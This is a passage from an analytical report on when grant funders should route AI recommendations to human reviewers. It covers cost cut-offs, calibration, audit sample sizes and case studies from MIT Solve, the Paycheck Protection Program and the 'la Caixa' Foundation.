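| Expected loss | Value of a check | Normal month | Volume doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | −£40 | 600 | 1,200 |
| £300 | £80 | 200 | 400 |
| £800 | £380 | 120 | 240 |
| £2,000 | £1,100 | 60 | 120 |
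| £5,000 | £2,900 | 20 | 40 |

In a normal month, 400 recommendations are worth checking and the reviewers can check them all. When volume doubles, 800 are worth checking, but the reviewers can still check only 400. The best use of those checks is to cover every case with an expected loss of £800 or more and let the £300 cases take effect automatically. Adding £80 to the price of a check produces this result, because it raises the cut-off from £167 to £300.

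The £80 is also what the funder loses for each check the shortage prevents, which comes to £32,000 a month for the 400 unchecked cases. The funder should therefore be willing to pay up to £180 per check for overtime or an outside reviewer. A doubling is plausible, given how fast applications to some schemes have grown.

If scarce committee time adds £100 to the cost of a committee review, the upper cut-off rises by £500, because the committee adds only 20 percentage points of detection over an individual check. Adding £100 to the cost of an individual check raises the lower cut-off by only £167.

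If the funder leaves the cut-off at £167 after volume doubles, 400 cases a month join a backlog that never clears. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) criticise a similar practice at social media companies, many of which remove posts above one fixed score, keep those below another, and have people review the rest. The review queue overflows when posts surge, and when posts are few, reviewers sit idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. Lykouris and Weng's alternative sends a post to review only if the loss this avoids exceeds the delay it causes to other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, it did substantially better than rules that don't account for the queue.

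A funder could apply the same idea by adding the cost of waiting to the cost of a check. Suppose the 400 monthly checks amount to 20 each working day, and each day of delay costs £2 per case. A case that joins a backlog of 400 waits 20 working days, which adds £40 to the cost of its check and raises the cut-off to £233. At a backlog of 800, the cut-off reaches £300, the least risky cases stop joining, and the queue stops growing, but by then each case waits two months. If the funder expects the surge, it should raise the cut-off at the start to avoid the queue.

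*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the problem of learning the model's error rate while the system is in use. In their system, a language model answers questions and experts check some of the answers. The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert checks it, and only after the question has waited in the queue. If a few early checks go well, the system can overestimate the model's accuracy on that kind of question, stop sending those answers to experts, and never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. To prevent this, the system uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises towards the observed rate as checks accumulate. Experts therefore review more of the uncertain kinds of case at first, unless the queue is so long that the delay would outweigh the benefit of checking.

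The remedy suits a new scheme with no record, but Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. Their tests used mathematics and medical exam questions, which have agreed answers. A grant reviewer's disagreement with a model is much weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

### Language models that escalate uncertain cases

Several recent methods use a language model to judge text and accept only some of its verdicts, based on confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) accepts a verdict only if the model's estimate of its own confidence clears a threshold, which is set so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the user chooses in advance. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guarantee assumes that more confident verdicts are less likely to conflict with human judgement,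 which may be false in practice. Its method trains a separate confidence estimator to reduce the problem.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a way to set a threshold using cases with known answers. Among the cases a threshold accepts for automatic decision, the number of errors plus one must not exceed the target error rate multiplied by the number accepted. The extra one allows for a possible error on the next case. If a funder wants no more than 5% of automatic decisions to be wrong, it needs at least 20 accepted test cases with no errors, 40 with one error, or 80 with three. The funder then uses the most permissive threshold that passes. If none passes, a person reviews every case.

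When Badshah and colleagues set a 10% limit, the observed error rates were 9.7% to 9.9%. The guarantee holds on average over many test sets, so it needs only a third as many error-free cases as the 95% rule of thumb, but an individual funder's error rate could still exceed the limit. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the test cases, which could easily change with a new call or an influx of AI-written applications. And it counts an error on £500 the same as one on £500,000, so a funder should set separate thresholds for awards of different sizes.

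Uncertain cases can go through another automated step before they reach a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the model can search for more evidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), uncertain cases go to a stronger model. The first judge, JEV, is a cheap commercial system that returns a verdict and a probability but no explanation. Its verdict stood when its confidence was at least 90%, and the remaining cases went to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. The same threshold sent 25% of ordinary comparisons to GPT-6 but 65% of those on a harder benchmark that included mathematics, logic and code, so a threshold that saves money in one funding scheme may save little in another.

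A second model is a limited safeguard because it can make the same mistakes as the first. On the harder benchmark, GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of the 75 cases that JEV got wrong. In 2,332 cases where JEV was completely confident, the two models were either both right or both wrong in all but two, so sending such cases to GPT-6 would add cost and almost no protection. Human reviewers might make different mistakes, which is a reason to keep them in the process even when a second model is more accurate than they are on average.

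Li and colleagues also found that models' confidence was useless when they judged general prose with no source to check it against. GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels only 56% of the time, while its average confidence was 96%. JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so no threshold could help. Its confidence was also less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. Both problems are relevant to judging the promise of a research proposal, because there is no reference answer and applicants use AI to polish their prose. A funder may therefore be able to rely on a model's confidence when it checks for missing accounts, but not when it judges scientific merit.

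### Calibration

The expected-cost rule needs the true probability of error, and a model's own estimate may be far from it. A funder can get a raw estimate by reading the probability the model assigns to its verdict, by asking the model how sure it is, or by running it several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict. Asking the model can be useless. In tests by Badshah and colleagues, a small model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

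To test calibration, staff take past cases that the model hasn't learned from and sort them into bands by stated chance of error. They then compare each band's stated figure with the share of recommendations that were wrong. If 500 cases have a stated chance of 2%, a calibrated model should make about 10 errors, though the count could range from about 4 to 16 by chance. A test of that size can detect a true rate of 8% but can't reliably tell 2% from 3%. Staff should run the test separately for approvals and rejections, and for different sizes of award where they have enough cases.

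Suppose a model's estimated chance of error is 2% for each of 1,000 claims of £5,000, but the true rate is 8%. The funder calculates an expected loss of £100 per claim, which is below the £167 cut-off, so it pays or refuses them all automatically. The true expected loss is £400 per claim. Checking would have reduced the total cost to £260 per claim, with £100 for the check and £160 for missed errors, so the funder loses £140,000 by relying on the model's estimate. If the estimate had been 8% and the true rate 2%, the funder would have wasted £40 per claim on unnecessary checks. Overconfidence costs more in this example, and it is harder to notice because nobody looks at the claims it affects.

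Miscalibration can also put cases in the wrong order for review even when the model correctly ranks them by chance of error. Suppose the model's estimated chance of error is 1% for a £100,000 award and 10% for a £20,000 award. The expected losses are £1,000 and £2,000, so the smaller award seems to need a reviewer more. If the true chances are 4% and 12%, the expected losses are £4,000 and £2,400, and the larger award should come first. A funder that rations checks by expected loss therefore can't rely on a correct ranking of probabilities alone.

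The usual correction is to replace each stated probability with the error rate observed among similar past cases. A cruder method, temperature scaling, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor. When Li and colleagues fitted it on a small sample for three tasks, it improved JEV's probabilities on new cases for one task and made them worse for the other two. A funder should therefore test a correction on new cases before using it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer best when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class can do better. For a funder, that would mean one set of cut-offs for recommended approvals and another for recommended rejections.

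Calibration also becomes less reliable when conditions change. As in the screening example at the start, the share of a model's rejections that are wrong rises with the share of applications that deserve full review. A funder that tests its model on one call and uses it on one with stronger applications will underestimate the chance of wrongful rejection. Funders should repeat the test when the applicant pool, the guidance or the model changes.

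### What the rule leaves out

The rule minimises total loss without accounting for who bears it. With a £167 cut-off, a recommendation on a £1,000 grant can take effect without review at a 16.7% chance of error, while one on a £50,000 grant goes to a reviewer if the chance exceeds 0.33%. Small organisations tend to ask for small grants, so they could face an error rate 50 times as high before anyone looked at their case. If the model also does worse on applications from one region or in a second language, the errors will be concentrated among those applications.

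A funder can limit this by setting a maximum chance of error for automatic decisions, whatever the size of the award. It can also measure wrongful rejections separately for each group and lower the cut-off where they are too common. Both measures raise the total cost according to the formula, so the funder has to decide how much extra cost it will accept for more equal treatment.

Legitimacy is another reason to depart from the rule. Applicants may more readily accept a refusal from a panel that has read their work than the same refusal from software, even if the panel makes as many mistakes. Elected officials may also want named people to answer for large awards. In those cases a committee is worth paying for even if it catches no more errors than one reviewer.

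A funder can estimate what it costs a village hall to close for the winter, but not the value of a line of research that nobody else will pursue. When a loss cannot be sensibly priced, it is more honest to send the case to people by a fixed rule than to invent a value for *L* that gives the same result. The same applies to errors with a common cause. One software fault that wrongly refuses claimants across a whole town could end public support for a scheme, but the formula treats it the same as scattered mistakes with the same total loss.

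## Automatic decisions and the audits that check them

The expected-cost rule depends most on a reliable error rate when decisions are automatic, but nobody reads those cases. Their risk also varies a lot, because funders use "automatic" for four different practices.

Software can clear a single item in a file, such as an invoice total that matches the claim form, so the reviewer can skip it. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese scheme for home-energy improvements that works this way.

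Software can also approve a whole application. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) came close to this in 2020. When software found no major problems with emergency loan applications, team leaders approved them in batches with little or no further review. *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) describes the practice. It is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

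The other two practices are rejecting a whole application and sorting applications into pass, fail and unclear. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-impact projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does both. According to its *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve's tool labels each application "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review", and staff decide only on applications in the last group.

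| Practice | Funder | Result of an undetected error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear one item | Portuguese energy scheme | Reviewer may approve a claim that contains a false detail |
| Approve an application | SBA | Ineligible borrower gets the money |
| Reject an application | MIT Solve | Good project goes out without a reading |
| Sort into three groups | MIT Solve | A wrong "Pass" costs reviewers time, and a wrong "Fail" ends the application |

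None of these funders lets a model award a research grant. Even at the "la Caixa" Foundation, people confirm each rejection.

### Clearing items in 80,000 Portuguese claims

The Portuguese scheme received about 80,000 claims for work such as new windows and solar panels, with an average of eleven documents each. Reviewers have to complete a checklist of more than 80 items per claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the documents and extracts details such as the buyer's name and the invoice total, and the software compares these with what the applicant entered. If the form gives €1,254 and the invoice €1,323, the software marks the item "Manual Check". If the amounts match, it marks the item "No Verification Needed". About 10% of documents were in formats the software couldn't handle, so it referred them to reviewers to check by hand. People made the decision on every claim.

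The software processed all the claims in under three weeks, at an average cost of €0.09 each, or about €7,200 in total. Marques and colleagues tested it on 200 claims with about 7,000 fields and found that reviewers could skip the manual check for 76% of the fields. That 76% includes some outputs with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit. The test gave each type of home improvement equal weight, although insulation and water-saving measures made up less than 2% of real claims, so the share may differ for the real mix of claims.

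The most serious error is clearing an item that contains a real discrepancy. Marques and colleagues found few of these, but a low rate per field adds up over a whole file. The test covered about 35 fields per claim, and reviewers could skip about 27 of them. If one in 1,000 of those skippable fields contained a discrepancy, and the errors were independent, about 2.7% of claims would have at least one, or roughly 2,100 of the 80,000. A match also shows only that the documents agree with the form, which an applicant can easily arrange by forging an invoice.

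Reviewers became 20.1% more productive, much less than one might expect from the 76%. The items that software can clear are probably the quickest to check by hand, and reviewers still have to do the rest of the work. Some experienced reviewers estimated that the tool saved them up to 40% of their time, while others struggled to use it or lost confidence after seeing mostly minor errors.

The appeal rate fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the tool was introduced, and requests for clarification fell from 2.13 to 2.05 per application. Marques and colleagues suggest that evaluators were making fewer mistakes. They may be right, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause. Evaluation had already started when the tool was introduced, so reviewers had more practice in the later period and may have been working on a different mix of claims. Applicants with recent decisions may also have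 had less time to appeal.

Appeals could fall because decisions got worse. People rarely appeal an approval, so if reviewers trust the tool and approve more claims, appeals will fall whether or not those approvals are correct. If refusals dropped from 40% to 32% of decisions, and refused applicants were as likely to appeal as before, the appeal rate would fall from 25.8% to 20.6%. A better test would use the tool on a random half of the claims, then have people check a sample of decisions from both halves without knowing which half each came from.

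### Drafting summaries for business grants

The same team built a tool for a €32 million scheme that helps small Portuguese companies expand abroad. These applications run to more than 50 pages, and assessing them takes more judgement than matching invoices. GPT-4o drafts a summary, checks for inconsistencies, and suggests scores and reasons for some sections. Reviewers can accept or change its drafts, so no part of the decision is automatic. The reviewers estimated that the tool could speed up their work by up to 30%.

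Marques and colleagues report that the similarity between the AI's summaries and the reviewers' rose from 0.77 out of 1 for 50 past applications summarised without AI to 0.99 for 11 that reviewers summarised with its help. Measures of shared wording also rose, from below 0.35 to above 0.9, so reviewers were probably keeping the AI's text almost unchanged. This is good evidence that they accepted the drafts, but it doesn't show that the drafts were accurate.

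A test on 764 past applications is more informative because reviewers had assessed them without AI. The model judged which of a company's planned activities were valid and classified them as marketing or organisational. Its answers matched the reviewers' about 70% of the time and tended to match the applicants' more often. A model that tends to accept applicants' claims may be useful for drafting, but it would be a poor choice for automatic approvals.

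### MIT Solve's three-way sort

MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications in 2025. Its AI screening tool estimates each application's probability of passing the first screening. Applications with a high probability pass, those with a low one fail, and staff decide the rest. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that screening all the applications by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each, and that the tool halved the time.

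Most of the time saved probably comes from applications that staff no longer screen. Wagh and Hanna report in *The Future of Grant-Making* that when the team had AI advise reviewers rather than decide cases in earlier research, individual reviews didn't get much faster. They found AI most reliable on objective criteria, such as whether a proposal included the required elements.

Staff rejected most of the "To Review" group, from 59% in the economic prosperity category to 73% in health. Only 3% of the group became semi-finalists, and under 1% became finalists or winners. MIT Solve is therefore considering changing its cut-offs so that more weak applications fail automatically. However, 3% is about 44 semi-finalists, if halving the time means that about half the applications, or 1,450, went to staff. The applications that staff passed tended to have higher probabilities, so a slightly stricter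 cut-off might lose few of these. MIT Solve could check by counting how many semi-finalists were only just above the current cut-off.

Staff also audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed, and agreed with it on 70. The tool had passed eight applications that staff would have failed, an error that later reviewers can correct. It had failed two that staff passed. When staff looked again, they decided the tool had been right about one of the two. The other was wrongly rejected, though reviewers thought the project would not have reached the semi-finals.

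One wrongful rejection in 80 cases is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that the rate is low. MIT Solve doesn't say how it chose the cases or how many were rejections. If the sample was random and included 40 rejections, the true rate of wrongful rejection could be as high as 11%.

The tool was also less reliable at explaining its decisions. In 53% of the applications that it and staff both rejected, staff thought at least one of the reasons it had selected was wrong. They judged 63% of its written explanations good enough to send to applicants. MIT Solve has decided not to send them yet, which is sensible because a wrong explanation might lead an applicant to spend months fixing a fault the project never had.

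### The Paycheck Protection Program

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) shows how automatic approval can go wrong on a much larger scale, although most of its screening used fixed rules rather than AI. During the pandemic, private lenders made about $800 billion in loans to small businesses. SBA guaranteed the loans in full and forgave them if borrowers met conditions such as spending enough of the money on wages. GAO found that in 2020 SBA checked only for duplicate applications before a loan went ahead, and lenders could rely on what borrowers said about themselves.

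SBA began screening the 5.1 million first-round loans in August 2020, after lenders had paid them out, and its software flagged about 2 million. In January 2021, when it had already approved 66% of the programme's funding, SBA began screening new applications before payment. The software applied 19 fraud rules and checked public records and Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that helps agencies find people and firms that may be ineligible for federal money.

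GAO reported that SBA announced in April 2020 that it would review every Paycheck Protection Program loan above $2 million, and later said it would also review selected smaller ones. The reviews of large loans were slow. *SBA's Paycheck Protection Program Loan Review Processes* (2022), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, found that SBA missed a 90-day deadline for forgiveness payments on 98.2% of loans above $2 million.

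Two million flagged loans were also too many to review by hand. In November 2020, SBA and a contractor introduced a machine-learning tool that rated forgiveness applications by fraud risk and cleared batches of flagged loans that seemed low-risk. The contractor had trained it on past reviews to identify loans likely to win approval. If past reviewers had often approved ineligible borrowers, the model would have learned to do the same. The tool also ranked only already flagged loans and didn't look for new suspicious patterns, which GAO identified as a weakness, according to MeriTalk.

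SBA's inspector general later sampled 176 of 25,634 loans to borrowers who matched a Do Not Pay record and found that SBA had cleared 92 of them with memos that didn't address the match (SBA OIG, 2024). From this sample it estimated that SBA had forgiven 48% of the matched loans, worth $1.4 billion, without verifying eligibility, according to Coleman Report's *SBA OIG Identifies Almost $4.6 Billion in Potentially Ineligible PPP Loans*. The failure in these cases occurred during manual review, after the software had flagged the loans. A funder that escalates a flagged case should therefore require the reviewer to record what resolved the flag.

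Other fraud raised no useful flag. GAO cites a finding that SBA had no controls aimed at detecting forged documents, which were common in PPP fraud. In one case, a man serving a prison sentence received about $41,000 for a business that didn't exist. He applied after the new screening was in place, and SBA forgave both of his loans.

SBA also flagged 37,938 loans as possibly ineligible after it had forgiven them. SBA OIG explains that, under SBA's guidance, recovering loans of $25,000 or less may not be a priority. Loans of that size made up 69% of the flagged loans but only about 10% of the $4.6 billion involved. Pursuing larger loans first recovers more money per case, but fraudsters may learn that small claims are less likely to be pursued.

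### Letting AI decide small or emergency grants

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might, in exceptional cases, accept AI decisions without human review. Their examples are small grants that are worth little compared with the expert time needed to assess them, emergency funding, and schemes that currently choose winners by lottery.

The argument about cost is strongest for small grants. In the British cost study, reviewers and panel members spent about £2,700 worth of time on each application, nearly the full value of a £3,000 grant. But a funder can keep human review without a full panel, since a member of staff could read a two-page application in ten minutes. The total saving can also be modest. Stanford Impact Labs' AI ranking cost about $2,800 less than its usual process, or roughly $40 for each of its 70 or so letters of interest, so keeping human review for all of them is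 cheap.

Emergency funding is less suited to automatic decisions, even though speed matters more there. Thelwall and colleagues argue that human experts may be more open to proposals about an emerging challenge, such as a new virus, and emergency calls are likely to be about such challenges. The PPP also shows how much money can go to the wrong people when an agency pays first and checks later. As a compromise, a funder could pay a first instalment automatically once software has confirmed the applicant's identity and eligibility, then have an expert read the proposal before paying the rest.

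A model would probably choose somewhat better projects than a lottery if its scores agree with reviewers' scores more often than chance. But an applicant who loses a lottery has a new chance next time, while a model may give the same applicant a low score every year because of an unusual topic or writing style.

Thelwall and colleagues raise several objections to a bigger role for AI. UKRI largely delegates its funding decisions to academics, so letting AI make them would shift responsibility to UKRI. Commercial models may reflect the political priorities of the companies that build them, which could affect funding for sensitive topics such as gender identity. They could also gradually harm a field by favouring some kinds of work over others. Some funders object on principle. In Candid's *Will foundations soon use AI to screen grant applications?*, one foundation calls using AI to screen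 applicants or make grant decisions "deplorable and morally bankrupt".

A funder can partly meet the objection about responsibility by naming an official who answers for the system and its errors. It can test for bias by auditing decisions. Harm to a field is harder to detect, because it may take years to appear and can occur even if no single decision looks wrong. The best protection against it is to limit the share of the budget that AI can award on its own.

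### Why rejected applications leave no evidence

A funder seldom learns anything more about an application it has rejected, so it may become overconfident in its model. For example, if a lender's model rejects every applicant from one town, the lender can't discover that some of them would have repaid their loans.

The funder can solve much of this problem by auditing a random sample of automatic rejections, giving each one a full review. Because the sample is random, the share of wrongful rejections in it is an unbiased estimate of the share among all automatic rejections.

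For research grants, the audit shows only whether experts would have funded the application, not whether the project would have succeeded. To find that out, the funder would have to fund some rejected projects. Lenders can do this more easily. Suppose a lender makes loans to 50 randomly chosen applicants whom its model rejected. Forty repay, and the lender loses money on the other ten. The model was wrong about roughly 80% of the applicants it rejected, with a plausible range of 66% to 90%.

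A sample of suspicious cases can't replace a random one. The 176 loans the inspector general reviewed show how SBA treated borrowers who matched a Do Not Pay record, but they provide no information about the 3.1 million first-round loans without a flag. SBA estimated likely fraud in its two main pandemic loan programmes at about $36 billion, partly from cases its own process had caught, while its inspector general put potential fraud at more than $200 billion. The definitions differ, but a large random sample judged by one agreed definition would have helped explain the gap. SBA also reviewed randomly selected loans by hand, a spokesperson says in POGO's *The Great Pandemic Swindle*.

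Targeted checks are still an efficient way to find errors. In the Indian screening study by Nagarajappa and colleagues, the language model rejected 715 proposals, 175 of them wrongly. The keyword list had kept 220 of those 715. Since the keyword list wrongly rejected only 68 proposals in total, at least 107 of the model's 175 mistakes were among those 220. By reading the 220, less than a third of the model's rejections, staff could have recovered at least 61% of the good proposals it had rejected. A random sample of the other 495 would let staff estimate how many good proposals both methods had missed.

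### How many cases to audit

The 3/*n* rule of thumb given earlier comes from the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true error rate is *p*. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a funder that finds no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

| Errors found in 300 cases | Error rate could be as high as | Errors in 10,000 automatic decisions |
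|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 260 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 350 |

Whether a 1% error rate is low enough depends on how much harm an error would do. Under the earlier cut-off of £167, that rate justifies automatic decisions only when an error would cost less than £16,700.

To estimate how many applications it gets wrong, the funder has to sample whole applications. The Portuguese test covered 7,000 fields from only 200 claims, and one blurry scan can cause several errors in the same claim. The funder also needs separate samples of approvals, rejections and any group it is worried about. If only 30 of the 300 cases come from one region and all 30 are correct, the error rate there could still be nearly 10%.

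Auditing takes up some of the time that automation saves. Checking 300 of MIT Solve's decisions at four minutes each would take about 20 hours, roughly a fifth of the time the tool saved. A foundation that rejects only 62 applications a year might as well have someone read all of them.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly overturn 2% of correct rejections, they will report about six errors in 300 cases even if the model made none. A second reader should check each disagreement, as happened at MIT Solve, where the tool turned out to be right in one of the two disputed rejections. The first reader shouldn't know what the model recommended or that the case is part of an audit. The funder should finish the audit before it sends the sampled applicants their rejections, so that it can still correct errors.

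It helps to decide in advance what audit result would stop automatic decisions. For example, a funder might suspend them if an audit of 300 cases finds four or more errors. This rule would catch a model with a 3% error rate about 98% of the time, and would wrongly suspend one with a 0.5% error rate in about one audit in 15.

### What appeals can and can't reveal

Appeals take a funder less work than audits because the applicant finds the case and explains what went wrong. One successful appeal can expose a fault that affects hundreds of other cases, such as software that misreads a common type of invoice. A funder should search for similar cases after each successful appeal.

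Appeals are a poor way to estimate an error rate because some groups appeal far more readily than others, even where everyone has a legal right to contest an automated decision. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 universities and 100 village groups, and 40 of the universities appeal but only five of the village groups do. If the funder counts errors by appeals, the model will appear to wrongly reject eight times as many universities as village groups. If the funder then retrains the model on successful appeals, the model will mostly improve for the applicants who were already best able to protect themselves.

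Appeals also expose almost no wrongful approvals, because the people who benefit have no reason to appeal. In a competition, an unsuccessful applicant may suspect that a worse project won, but usually can't read the winning proposal to check.

### Retraining, and applicants who adapt

Retraining a model on recent decisions can help it keep up with new priorities and research topics, but it can also reinforce old mistakes. The "la Caixa" Foundation trains its model on successful applications from previous years, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. In 2025 the model flagged 122 of 714 applications as having a low chance of success.

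If a funder automatically rejected all such applications, the next year's training data would contain no successes among them, and the model would give similar applications an even lower chance of success. The human check at "la Caixa" reduces this danger, because a flagged application can still win and enter the training data as a success. A funder that rejects automatically can get the same benefit by adding its audit sample to the training data. It should keep some audited cases out of training and use them to test the new model.

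A model needs a new audit whenever it is retrained or its supplier updates it. Running the old and new versions on the same past applications gives an early warning, and staff can read the cases where the results differ before switching to the new version.

Applicants change their behaviour too. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from NIH and the US National Science Foundation between 2021 and 2025. Proposals that showed heavy use of language models were less distinct from recently funded projects. They were also more likely to win funding at NIH, but the study found no such link at the National Science Foundation.

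The study doesn't prove that AI-written text caused the higher success rate at NIH, since applicants who use AI may differ in other ways. But it suggests a problem for any funder that trains a model on past winners. If applicants use AI to make their proposals more like past awards, the model is likely to score those proposals higher even if the ideas are no better. If those proposals win and become training data, the model will favour similar text even more the following year.

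An audit of rejections alone would miss most applicants who tailor their writing to the model, because those who succeed are approved. Funders should therefore audit approvals as well, and ask applicants for evidence that is harder to produce with a language model, such as a short interview or a bank record sent directly by the bank. They should also watch for sudden changes in scores. If the share of applications that pass automatically jumps from 30% to 50% in a year, staff should read a sample of the new passes before the funder pays anyone.

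## Checks by individual reviewers

The earlier cut-offs were based on illustrative figures, with individual reviewers catching 60% of wrong recommendations and overturning 2% of correct ones. Some of the best evidence from a real funder comes from the "la Caixa" Foundation, which ran its AI screen alongside a normal round of peer review before letting it remove any proposals.

### How the "la Caixa" Foundation screens proposals

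The foundation runs an annual competition for biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, with grants of up to €1 million. Only 4% to 7% of proposals win in a typical recent round. Reviewers had complained about immature proposals, according to Briefly's summary of a report in *Nature*.

In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe how the screen works. They all work for the foundation or its suppliers, but they report the screen's failures in some detail. The screen uses three language models specialised in biomedical text, which the foundation trained on the full text of past proposals and on reviewers' scores from 1 to 8. Each model puts a new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class was for expected scores below 5.54. The models receive no personal information about applicants.

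The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on the foundation's selection committees then examine it separately. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to peer review like any other.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Restored | Removed | Share of flags restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (parallel run) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only | 26% |
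| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |
| 2026 | 800 | Not given | Not given | 78 | Not known |

The first two rows come from Carbonell Cortés and colleagues. For 2025, Briefly gives the numbers flagged and restored, and CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* (2025) confirms the other totals. The last row comes from CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* (2026), which adds that one more applicant withdrew after a flag.

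The reviewers also receive charts that show how each section of a proposal affects the models' prediction. The software scores each section alone, then scores the whole proposal without that section. In one example, leaving out the section on ethical and social issues raised the score. A reviewer can see from this which section resembles those in weak proposals, but not what is wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider the lack of good explanations the system's main limitation.

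### What the parallel run found

In 2022 every proposal went through normal peer review, whatever the models recommended. Reviewers also read the 216 proposals that at least one model had flagged as bottom class, plus 13 that no model had flagged. They knew the batch included a few unflagged proposals. The foundation then compared the reviewers' verdicts with the real results.

None of the 30 restored proposals had reached the interview stage. But two proposals that both reviewers wanted to discard had gone on to win funding. The models had flagged one, but the other was among the 13 without a flag, so the reviewers would never have seen it in normal use.

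The full system would therefore have lost one winning project. If about 5% of proposals won that year, removing 86 at random would have lost about four, so the screen did better than chance. That advantage came from the models, because none of the 30 proposals the reviewers restored won, and they discarded the winning one. Restoring 30 of the 116 at random would also have missed the winner about three times out of four. One case is far too few to estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, but the trial provides no evidence that they caught any.

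In the next round, in 2023, reviewers restored 35 proposals, of which one reached the interviews and none won. Over the two rounds, they restored 65 proposals, and none won. At the usual 5% success rate, about three would have won, so the models were probably right that most of these proposals were weak.

The descriptions of the two lost winners both differed greatly from those of projects that normally succeed. The flagged one had also divided the experts in the real competition, some of whom thought its impact would be too local. People who have sat on past committees know what usually wins, and models are trained on those committees' decisions, so both may undervalue the same unusual proposals. A funder could reduce this risk by choosing at least one of the two reviewers from outside its usual circle.

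### How much work the screen saves

At least three experts review each proposal that passes the screen. Removing 76 proposals in 2025 therefore avoided at least 228 full reviews. The screen required 244 short checks, two for each of the 122 flagged proposals, so it saved time only because a check is much quicker than a review.

If a full review takes five hours, as reviewers reported in the British cost study, the removals saved 1,140 hours. The foundation doesn't publish how long the checks take. At half an hour each, they took 122 hours, which leaves a net saving of about 1,020 hours, or 9.5% of the time needed to review all 714 proposals. At two hours each, the net saving falls to about 650 hours, or 6%.

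The screen spared each of the 284 participating experts less than one review on average. Many reviewers in the 2022 trial doubted that such a small saving was worth the effort, and some suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screening. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reply that any reduction helps, and that the same system could save more in a larger programme. They also say that about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, so a lottery at that stage would fund some of them. If that share applied in 2023, the screen removed 63 immature proposals and let about 130 through, so it caught roughly a third of them.

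### What nobody knows about the removed proposals

Since 2023, removed proposals have had no peer review, so the only evidence of how many would have won funding comes from the 2022 parallel run. One of the 86 proposals removed in that run won funding (1.2%), but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 5.4%. The foundation removed 217 proposals across the 2023, 2025 and 2026 rounds. Two or three of those would have won funding at the 2022 rate, and about 12 at the upper limit. The foundation has also retrained its models since 2022, so the rate may have changed.

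It could find out by sending a small audit sample of removed proposals to full review. Auditing ten a year would require at least 30 reviews, about an eighth of the number the screen avoided in 2025. Retraining makes an audit more important, because Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect later models to be trained on removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, even though these proposals have no peer-review score.

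The published results allow a rough check by gender. In 2025 and 2026, the screen removed 77 of 667 proposals led by women (11.5%) and 75 of 837 led by men (9.0%), counting the applicant who withdrew. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap is too small to establish bias, but the foundation should keep watching it. Publishing flags and restorations by gender would show whether any gap comes from the models or the reviewers.

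Removal also now has more serious consequences for applicants. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation CaixaResearch Health Call 2025*, they could not appeal but could apply again the next year. The foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) bars the lead researchers of removed proposals from leading one in the following round, and its *2027 Call* (2026) keeps this rule. A researcher whose proposal is wrongly removed can therefore lose two years' chances to lead a funded project.

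Applicants might eventually be able to test their own drafts. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025), in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, list public access to the algorithm among the foundation's plans, along with a project to explain its results. Access would let researchers find out that a proposal looks immature before submitting it. It would also let them reword a weak proposal until it passes the algorithm, although peer reviewers would still have to approve it.

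### The reviewers' objection to knowing about the flag

After the parallel run, the reviewers told the foundation that they could not read a proposal neutrally if they knew an algorithm had already discarded it. Agreeing with the algorithm's recommendation is also easier than disagreeing, because a reviewer who agrees doesn't have to justify a personal judgement.

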